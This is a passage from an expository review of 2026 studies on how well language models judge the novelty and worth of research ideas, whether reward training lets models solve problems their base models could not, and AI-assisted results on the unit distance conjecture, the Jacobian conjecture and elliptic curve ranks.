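In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test in August 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best score was 17.1. Five of the six never correctly gave a 1 or a 5, and their verdicts clustered on 3 and 4. The researchers call this a bias toward "medium novelty" and argue that the models contain a more accurate judgment than they output. The rubric may be partly responsible. It describes a 3 as an idea that has aspects in prior work but may combine known approaches in new ways, which fits nearly any research idea.

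Schopf and colleagues trained a probe to extract the judgment they think the models hold. The model first reasons about the idea in words, without giving a score. The probe, a simple classifier, then predicts the score from the activations in the model's last layer, and the model writes a justification for that score. They trained the probe on 1,104 ideas with reviewers' scores. Across nine open models, macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, on average 22 percent better than the best alternative for each model. The smallest Gemma model did better than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

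This shows that the activations contain some information about how reviewers will score an idea, and that the stated verdicts don't reflect it. The amount is small, since random scores would reach 18.5. Little of it seems to come from the reasoning. A probe reading the activations at the first word of the reasoning averaged about 20.0 over the nine models, against 22.3 at the last word. As with the probes for correct answers, it took the researchers' labels to turn the information into a judgment.

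### Questions written by people and by models

Unlike giving an absolute score, choosing between two ideas doesn't require a sense of where the boundaries between scores lie. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria compared research questions directly in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (June 2026). They chose research questions because judging a full proposal also means judging its method and feasibility.

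The benchmark RQ-Bench contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent, well-cited computer-science papers. Language models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper and the gaps its authors had tried to fill, then wrote down the question the paper answered. Six models received the same earlier works and wrote five questions each. Their questions were usually on the authors' topic but rarely matched the authors' question.

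Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question higher on non-obviousness than the authors' question in 27 percent of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When the judges saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49 percent.

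The researchers then asked two experts in the field to make the same comparison on 50 randomly chosen cases, without telling them which question came from a model. The experts rated only non-obviousness, the quality closest to surprise.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
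| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60 percent of cases, and the model judges agreed with each other in 52 percent. An expert and a model judge agreed in only 22 to 40 percent.

These agreement rates are weaker evidence about individual questions than they seem. Two people who had the experts' overall preferences but otherwise chose at random would agree about 49 percent of the time. The corresponding figure is 47 percent for the two model judges and 18 to 36 percent for pairs of an expert and a model judge. All the observed rates are only a little higher. So the experts and the model judges clearly preferred different kinds of question, but with 50 cases there is little evidence that even the two experts agreed on which particular questions were the least obvious.

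GPT-5.5 had the advantage of entering the best of five questions against one from the authors. But the authors' question was reconstructed from a finished paper, so it benefited from knowledge of what had worked, whereas GPT-5.5 had only the earlier literature. An expert may also have recognised a well-known paper behind an unlabelled question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the final wording of the authors' questions, so the experts weren't simply reacting to a machine's prose style.

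The model judges didn't specifically favour their own work. In side-by-side scoring over the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated GPT-5.5's questions less obvious than the authors' in 79 percent of cases, and its own in 70 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 53 percent of cases for both GPT-5.5's and Gemini's questions, and in just under 50 percent for its own. Unlike the leniency that models show toward their own wrong answers, this preference was for machine-written questions generally, so replacing the judge with a model from another developer would not remove it.

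The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions looked like gaps in the literature but were narrow, often a small change to one of the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this narrowness by how similar in meaning each question was to the earlier papers. The authors' questions were more similar than the models', so similarity doesn't measure narrowness. Next they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to score, from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or measurement. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the best of each model's five questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55.

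The judge had overrated the novelty of machine-written questions, but it could detect what the experts disliked about them when asked about that specifically. The researchers knew to ask only because the experts had told them.

### Changing the prompt changes the verdict

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) shows that judgments of novelty depend heavily on the request. The evaluation used written reviews to help label ICLR 2026 submissions. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a rating in the top tenth of its area. Papers at the opposite extreme counted as less novel. A second test paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt, without access to the literature.

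The second test assumes that every such idea is less novel than a top paper. To check this, a computer-science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing the sources. The professor chose the human idea every time.

Sternlicht and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models as judges. When the models sorted human ideas into two categories, one idea at a time, their macro-F1 was between 61 and 81, where guessing gives about 50. Current models can therefore separate the extremes to some degree, an ability that did not show up on the five-point scale.

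However, the judgments changed with the prompt. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8 percent of them.

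The finding holds even if the labels are wrong. When two prompts lead to different verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong. The two prompts led to different verdicts on 55.8 percent of pairs, so the worse prompt must have been wrong on at least 27.9 percent.

No prompt was best for all judges. Removing a warning against trivial or incremental ideas raised GPT-5.4's score on single ideas by ten points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost seven. GPT-5.4 was the steadier of the two on pairs of human-written ideas, but it collapsed when machine-written ideas were introduced. A developer who validates a judge on published papers, as many do, may therefore learn little about how it will handle a model's ideas. Rewriting all the ideas in one format to remove differences in style made the instability worse.

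Developers often use such judges to show that a new system has better ideas than an old one. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, and found that changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It also shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points, enough to create or erase a reported improvement.

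### Searching the literature

Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related papers published before the submission deadline, which might show whether an idea was already in the literature. The abstracts helped some judges, by 16 points at most, and made no difference to others or made them worse.

They read ten cases in which reading the abstracts had changed the judge's verdict from right to wrong. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing parts. In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad assembly of known parts, but then called it novel because none of the five papers contained all of those parts.

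Better searching didn't solve the problem. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search the web without limit but scored 78 on the test with machine-written ideas. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which had only the five abstracts, and the judge cost ten times as much. Two novelty-checking systems designed by other researchers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt.

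A search of earlier work can show that an idea is old if it finds the idea. If it finds only the parts, someone still has to decide whether combining them was obvious, and the papers rarely discuss that. Whether the idea is new then depends on whether the combination would surprise experts, as well as on what has already been published.

### Is the idea worth pursuing?

A new idea may not be worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests judgments of overall worth in AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The field suits such a test because many of its questions concern future systems, so there is often nothing to measure yet.

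Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals in the study, three for each of 45 questions about a safety problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals if a researcher scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. No proposal appears more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with that researcher's preference.

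Using scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. Another estimate, based only on pairs for which one person had scored both proposals, was 83 percent, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The others scored as low as about 41 percent, and none was reliably different from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 percent but did not consistently help the other models tested.

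Some of the errors came from the order in which the models saw the two proposals. Changing it moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Other errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the models had been instructed not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where it mostly preferred the proposal that the researcher had marked down. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, which suggests that part of the gap comes from a correctable misreading of the task.

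Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE*'s conclusion that models do worse than human researchers, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models had not. One of its creators replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time as well as a simulated discussion, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models could not search the web.

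The objection about discussion matters because, before the researchers talked, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. After the discussion, agreement reached 68 percent for preferences held with strong confidence and stayed near or below 50 percent for the rest.

### Training a judge on journals' decisions

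Asking a model for its opinion works badly, so one alternative is to train it on decisions a field has already made. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published each paper. They divided journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. A model had to predict the journal's tier from this pitch, and random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

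In management research they also recruited people. The test there had 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025.

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
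| Qwen3-4B after training on 4,479 labelled pitches | 59.2% |

The trained model had only 4 billion parameters, and training it took about one hour on one graphics processor. In the other seven fields, the best trained models scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology). The models' confidence was also informative, as they averaged 94.6 percent accuracy on the tenth of the pitches they were most confident about.

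The comparison with editors needs some care. Only about three editors voted on each pitch, and the 41.6 percent figure excludes 31 pitches with tied votes. The task was also unfamiliar to the editors, who normally see the methods and results, while the model had trained on thousands of examples of it.

The frontier models did badly partly because they rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never put any pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of them in a single tier. This is the medium-novelty problem in another field. When Gong and colleagues instead showed two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7 percent (guessing gives 50). GPT-4.1 scored 76.0 percent before training on journal tiers and 84.3 percent after. So the frontier models could rank the pitches quite well, and their main weakness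 was in placing the boundaries between tiers. Much of what the training added may have been skill at placing those boundaries.

### What the trained judge has learned

The trained model predicts where an article appeared, which depends on the quality of the idea, but also on the article's topic, the theories it cites and how well its style of argument suits the journal. Gong and colleagues argue that the model can't be relying on surface cues like these, because untrained models would then have done better than chance. But an untrained model may be unable to match the cues to journal tiers, and training would teach it to do so.

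Their other tests give mixed evidence. When they shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, removing much of the framing, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, so some of what it had learned did not depend on the wording. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, which suggests that it had relied heavily on the form of the pitches. Models trained on management journals did little better than chance in other fields, where the largest averaged 37.9 percent and the smallest 32.4 percent, so most of the learned judgment was specific to management.

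Standards also change over time. A model trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the recent pitches, while the same kind of model trained on recent data scored 58.3 percent. The older-data model gave the top rating about 50 percent too often, probably because the best journals have become harder to get into.

A more serious limit is that every pitch came from a published article, even in the lowest tier, so the model saw no ideas that editors had rejected everywhere or that researchers had abandoned. It was also never tested on ideas written by a model. Sternlicht and colleagues found instability on such ideas, so the skill may not carry over. Gong and colleagues warn that a judge like this may inherit journals' documented preference for incremental over novel work, and could then reject the surprising ideas that a search for novelty is meant to find. They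 recommend using it to sort submissions and having people decide the uncertain cases.

### When experts disagree

The labels in all these studies come from people, who agree only weakly about new ideas. The editors in the management study had a kappa of 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on rough order than on exact tiers. Gong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review, in which the average kappa was 0.17.

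Weak agreement limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability h, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = h² + (1 − h)²

With 77 percent agreement, as in TASTE, h, the share of labels that are right, is about 87 percent, so a perfect judge would match only 87 percent of the labels. Fable 5, which matched 60 percent, would have picked the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. If the labels had been the researchers' scores before discussion, which had 53 percent agreement, a perfect judge would have matched only about 62 percent, which is hard to distinguish from Fable 5's 60 percent on 92 pairs.

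To get around this, researchers discard the cases on which people disagree. RINoBench lost 45 percent of its papers this way. Sternlicht and colleagues kept only papers from the top and bottom of the ratings, and TASTE kept only clear preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves only the easier decisions in the test. Someone choosing among several plausible ideas mostly faces the kind of cases these benchmarks discarded, and models probably do worse on those than the published scores suggest, as people do.

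Talking helped the safety researchers because some of their disagreements came from simple mistakes. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work. But in 23 percent they expected different results from a technique, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A model that disagrees with the label for either of these last two reasons has not necessarily made a mistake.

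Experts can agree and still be wrong. A panel of doctors in 1982 would probably have agreed that the bacterial theory of ulcers was not worth pursuing, though biopsies and drug trials later changed doctors' minds. A benchmark built from the panel's scores would have penalised any model that recommended the theory.

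## Does what a model learned in training limit what it can find?

Even a good judge can only choose among the ideas it receives, so better judgment won't help if a model almost never produces the idea that would solve a problem. Some researchers argue that reward training can't remove this limit, because it works only on outputs the model has already produced.

### Why a rare success earns no reward

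Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly once in a million attempts. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 1 percent. An even chance takes about 700,000 attempts, and a 95 percent chance takes three million. Reward training usually samples only a handful of answers to a question at a time. With eight, about one group in 125,000 would contain a success.

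A group without a success teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why for GRPO, the reward-training method in most of the studies below. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then computes

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

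and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The questions that lie furthest beyond a model's ability therefore contribute nothing to its training.

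A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts may still have every skill the solution requires. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If something confirmed each step before the model moved on, it would need about 40 single-step attempts on average.

### Do base models already reach the solutions?

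Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reward training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

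The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models caught up and then moved ahead when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of its attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 10 to 45 percent, but the average chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 99.9 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during a training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5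 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school word problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

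They conclude that reward training makes a base model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. They also found an exception. A model trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts each had.

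Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct answer within k attempts, assuming something else can recognise it. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also produces 255 wrong answers, and small models are often poor at telling the correct answer from the wrong ones. For a user without an answer key, raising the success rate from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2 is therefore a large gain, even if pass@256 stays the same.

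### Problems that the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where reward training went well beyond the base model. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one kind of puzzle, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training text.

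A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward left it at zero, as the calculation above predicts. Sun and colleagues then tried a warm-up that rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The warm-up gave the model something to learn from, but on its own it left the rate of fully correct programs below 0.01 percent. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test, and then the rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. The final model solved the whole test set.

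Zero successes in 128 attempts therefore didn't mark a fixed limit. Partial credit helped in roughly the same way as confirming single steps does in the 20-step example. But on a harder family of puzzles, the partial scores rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed every test. Partial credit presumably helps only when passing more tests brings a program closer to a correct one.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separated two reasons a model might never succeed. It might lack a skill that the solution needs, or it might have all the skills but never combine them. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. F turns 58213 into 82135, and G then turns that into 12135. In each problem, the model had to give a sequence of two to four operations. Small language models first trained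 on worked examples, and then all received the same reward training. The table gives the percentage of new problems that two of the models solved in one attempt.

| Worked examples before reward training | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after rewards | Gemma-3-1B, before and after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, always separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
| F and G separately, plus 100 combined sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
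| F, plus 300 combined sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 |

Qwen could carry out both operations perfectly, but reward training didn't teach it to combine them, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. Gemma began in the same state but improved. According to its logs, before reward training Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts on each, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

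Reward training let Qwen solve many problems that it previously couldn't solve in 64 attempts. With 100 combined sequences, its pass@64 rose from 18.0 to 48.2 percent.

Other work also finds that reward training can teach models to combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that small models learned to combine skills through rewards once they had learned each skill separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 20 from 2, 3 and 7 as 2 × (3 + 7). After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and with new arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases,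 reward training can succeed only if the base model already covers good outputs well enough.

Cai and colleagues got around the problem by adding a teacher's worked solutions to reward training. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find which ones a model solved only after more than 32 attempts and which it never solved. They picked ten of each kind, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to those 20 problems, and then continued with ordinary reward training. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reward training alone left it 0.5 points below them. Each round used only 20 solutions, but because they came from a teacher, the result supports the finding by Yue and colleagues that a teacher can extend what a model can solve, and isn't evidence that rewards alone would have done so.

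These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Reward training makes a model do more often what it already does sometimes. As one step becomes more reliable, full solutions that include it become more common, and some of them then appear often enough to be rewarded themselves. To start, this process needs a few early successes, or partial credit in their place.

### Which choices reward training changes

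In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues looked for which choices make a reward-trained model better. They tested power sampling, and they also let a trained model intervene while its base model, Qwen3-4B, was writing solutions to 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

At each step, both models read the text so far. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the program drew a token from the base model's probabilities. If they disagreed, it used the trained model's most probable token. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but this hybrid recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from reward training.

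| How the answer was written | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and that word accounts for about a third of the gain. Perhaps it steers the base model toward text in which someone thinks a problem through.

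The later choices matter more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often does, its success rate fell to 4.5 percent. In successful hybrid answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2 percent involved words like "Alright" or "Wait". Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, which would mean that part of what the training adds is evaluation.

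The average hybrid answer had 6,217 tokens, and the trained model chose about 4 percent of them, or about 250. Each choice also affects the text after it. Hybrid answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own answers, although the base model wrote 96 percent of their tokens.

At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6 and 61.4 percent, matching the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The hybrid solved 67.5 percent. Its lead is statistically reliable over the trained model but not quite over the base model. The hybrid also runs two models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that reward training created solutions the base model could never reach. The results do suggest that a trained model's own pass@256 understates what it has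 learned, since its choices were more useful when the base model supplied the variety.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which Franceschelli and Musolesi apply to AI agents. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were inconceivable before, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

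Image generators are the best understood case of combining. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli use two restrictions built into these networks to explain why they don't just copy their training images. Each pixel's update depends only on a small patch around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The update therefore can't depend on which training image the whole picture resembles, or on where in the picture a patch sits. As the network removes noise, it pulls each patch toward similar patches from anywhere in any training image. The result is a mosaic of patches that each resemble part of some training image, though the whole picture may not resemble any of them.

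A mosaic of 16 regions, each taken from any of 1,000 photographs, could be assembled in 10^48 ways. Neighbouring patches have to fit together, which rules out most of these combinations, but far more remain than any training set contains. Kamb and Ganguli turned the theory into formulas that need no training, and for simple networks the formulas closely predicted the pictures the networks produced, pixel by pixel. The match was looser for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. The theory also suggests why such pictures can contain errors like a shirt with three sleeves, since a purely local process doesn't check the total number of sleeves.

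Sun and colleagues used Boden's kinds of creativity to test what a language model had learned from rewards. They trained it to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving shape, then gave it three types of new problems.

- For exploring, they made the training problems harder. The model solved 50 to 75 percent of the easy variants, 15 to 50 percent of the medium ones and fewer than 10 percent of the hard ones.
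- For combining, they joined features that it had met only separately, such as gravity and a moving box. It solved 60 to 70 percent of these, up from nearly none before the training.
- For transforming, they used situations that behave in a qualitatively different way, such as a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path for ever. It solved almost none.

The last result is weak evidence about transformation in Boden's sense, because a ball that repeats its path still obeys the rules the model trained on, and solving the problem doesn't change how people think of motion.

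Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current agents can combine and explore but can't transform. An agent chooses its steps by predicting probable text, so it stays within the ways of thinking that people have already written down. This holds even when an agent writes itself a new tool, because the same model writes the tool. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow one exception, for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, so their argument is strongest for base models and much less certain for models with extensive reward training. They also say that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, so their conclusion would be hard to refute by experiment.

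### Three mathematical results from 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, much stronger models found things that nobody had known.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With neighbors one unit apart, a row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. In a large grid with that spacing, most points also have 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum works in either order and with either sign. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

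OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder reports that Sawin described the gain as roughly one percent more pairs with each doubling of the points. Since 2^0.014 is about 1.01, that one percent is the increase in pairs per point, and it stays the same with every doubling.

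*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces where the ideas in the model's proof came from. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems called number fields. Its proof needs an endless sequence of ever larger fields that stay well behaved in a precise sense. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich had long guaranteed that such sequences exist, and other mathematicians had used them to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. A key counting step resembles an earlier argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the idea of using number fields against the conjecture was not entirely new either.

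The new idea was to let the size of the number field grow without limit, whereas earlier work had counted the relevant numbers within one fixed field. Alon and colleagues quote the model's written reasoning, which raises the possibility that the enormous size was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This looks like a correct judgment that the idea was worth pursuing, and it went against what most experts believed. One success doesn't show how often such judgments by the model are right.

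The experts' belief also helps explain why nobody had found the construction. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* points out that even someone looking for a counterexample would probably not have pursued such a difficult approach without an early sign of success. In the same article, Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, says that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

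The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The inverse of this map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant has a polynomial inverse (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao's blog, 2026). A single map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

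On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced such a map in three variables. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement also credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

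The counterexample uses only polynomials and a determinant, so the only thing missing was the right choice among a vast number of maps. Three polynomials of degree 5 or less in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 possible maps. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample, though checking it is very quick. Some structure in the model's search must have narrowed the choice, but nobody has fully explained it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that simple properties explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

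The elliptic curve records relied most directly on an existing method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution can generate others. For example, the tangent to this curve at x = 3, y = 5 meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number. Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

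| Result | What people already knew | What the search added |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Erdős's grid, number fields and endless sequences of them | The decision to let the field grow without limit, and a proof that this works |
| Jacobian counterexample | Polynomials, determinants and the conjecture itself | One particular set of terms and coefficients |
| Elliptic curve records | The equations and Elkies's technique | Particular curves of higher rank |

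In Boden's terms, the unit distance proof is mostly combinational, since it applies number theory to a question in geometry. The other two results are exploratory. None of the three clearly transforms mathematics, though the line is hard to draw. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, gives "a moderated yes" on whether the proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and he expects number theorists to look closely at other questions in geometry.

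### What "bounded" can mean

The claim that training limits what a model can find could be about the ingredients the model has, the combinations it can make from them, or the effort needed to search.

Of these limits, the one on ingredients is the most plausible for a model working alone. In Qu's experiment, models that had never seen operation G stayed at zero whatever the rewards. But a model can receive a new ingredient from a teacher, a document or an experiment. The mathematical results don't test this limit, because their ingredients were already in the literature. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it could make that discovery.

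The evidence suggests that models can find combinations that don't occur in their training text. They solved Countdown puzzles with new arrangements of operations and wrote simulations combining features that had appeared only separately in training. The unit distance proof combined ideas from the literature in a way that was new to the experts who examined it.

Search effort still limits what a model can find, and more computing power raises that limit only slowly. In the example where each step succeeds half the time, every extra step doubles the number of attempts needed, so a thousand times as many attempts allows only about ten more steps. With a reliable signal after each step, an extra step adds about two attempts.

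## What changes when something outside the model tests the output?

The step-by-step signal that makes a long search feasible can come from an outside test. An outside test is a check whose result the model doesn't produce, such as a measurement, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a person's choice.

### Propose, test and keep

AlphaEvolve, which Google built around its Gemini language models, applies an outside test to every attempt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure and uses the system to speed up computing on encrypted data.

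1. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database, and language models write modified versions of them.
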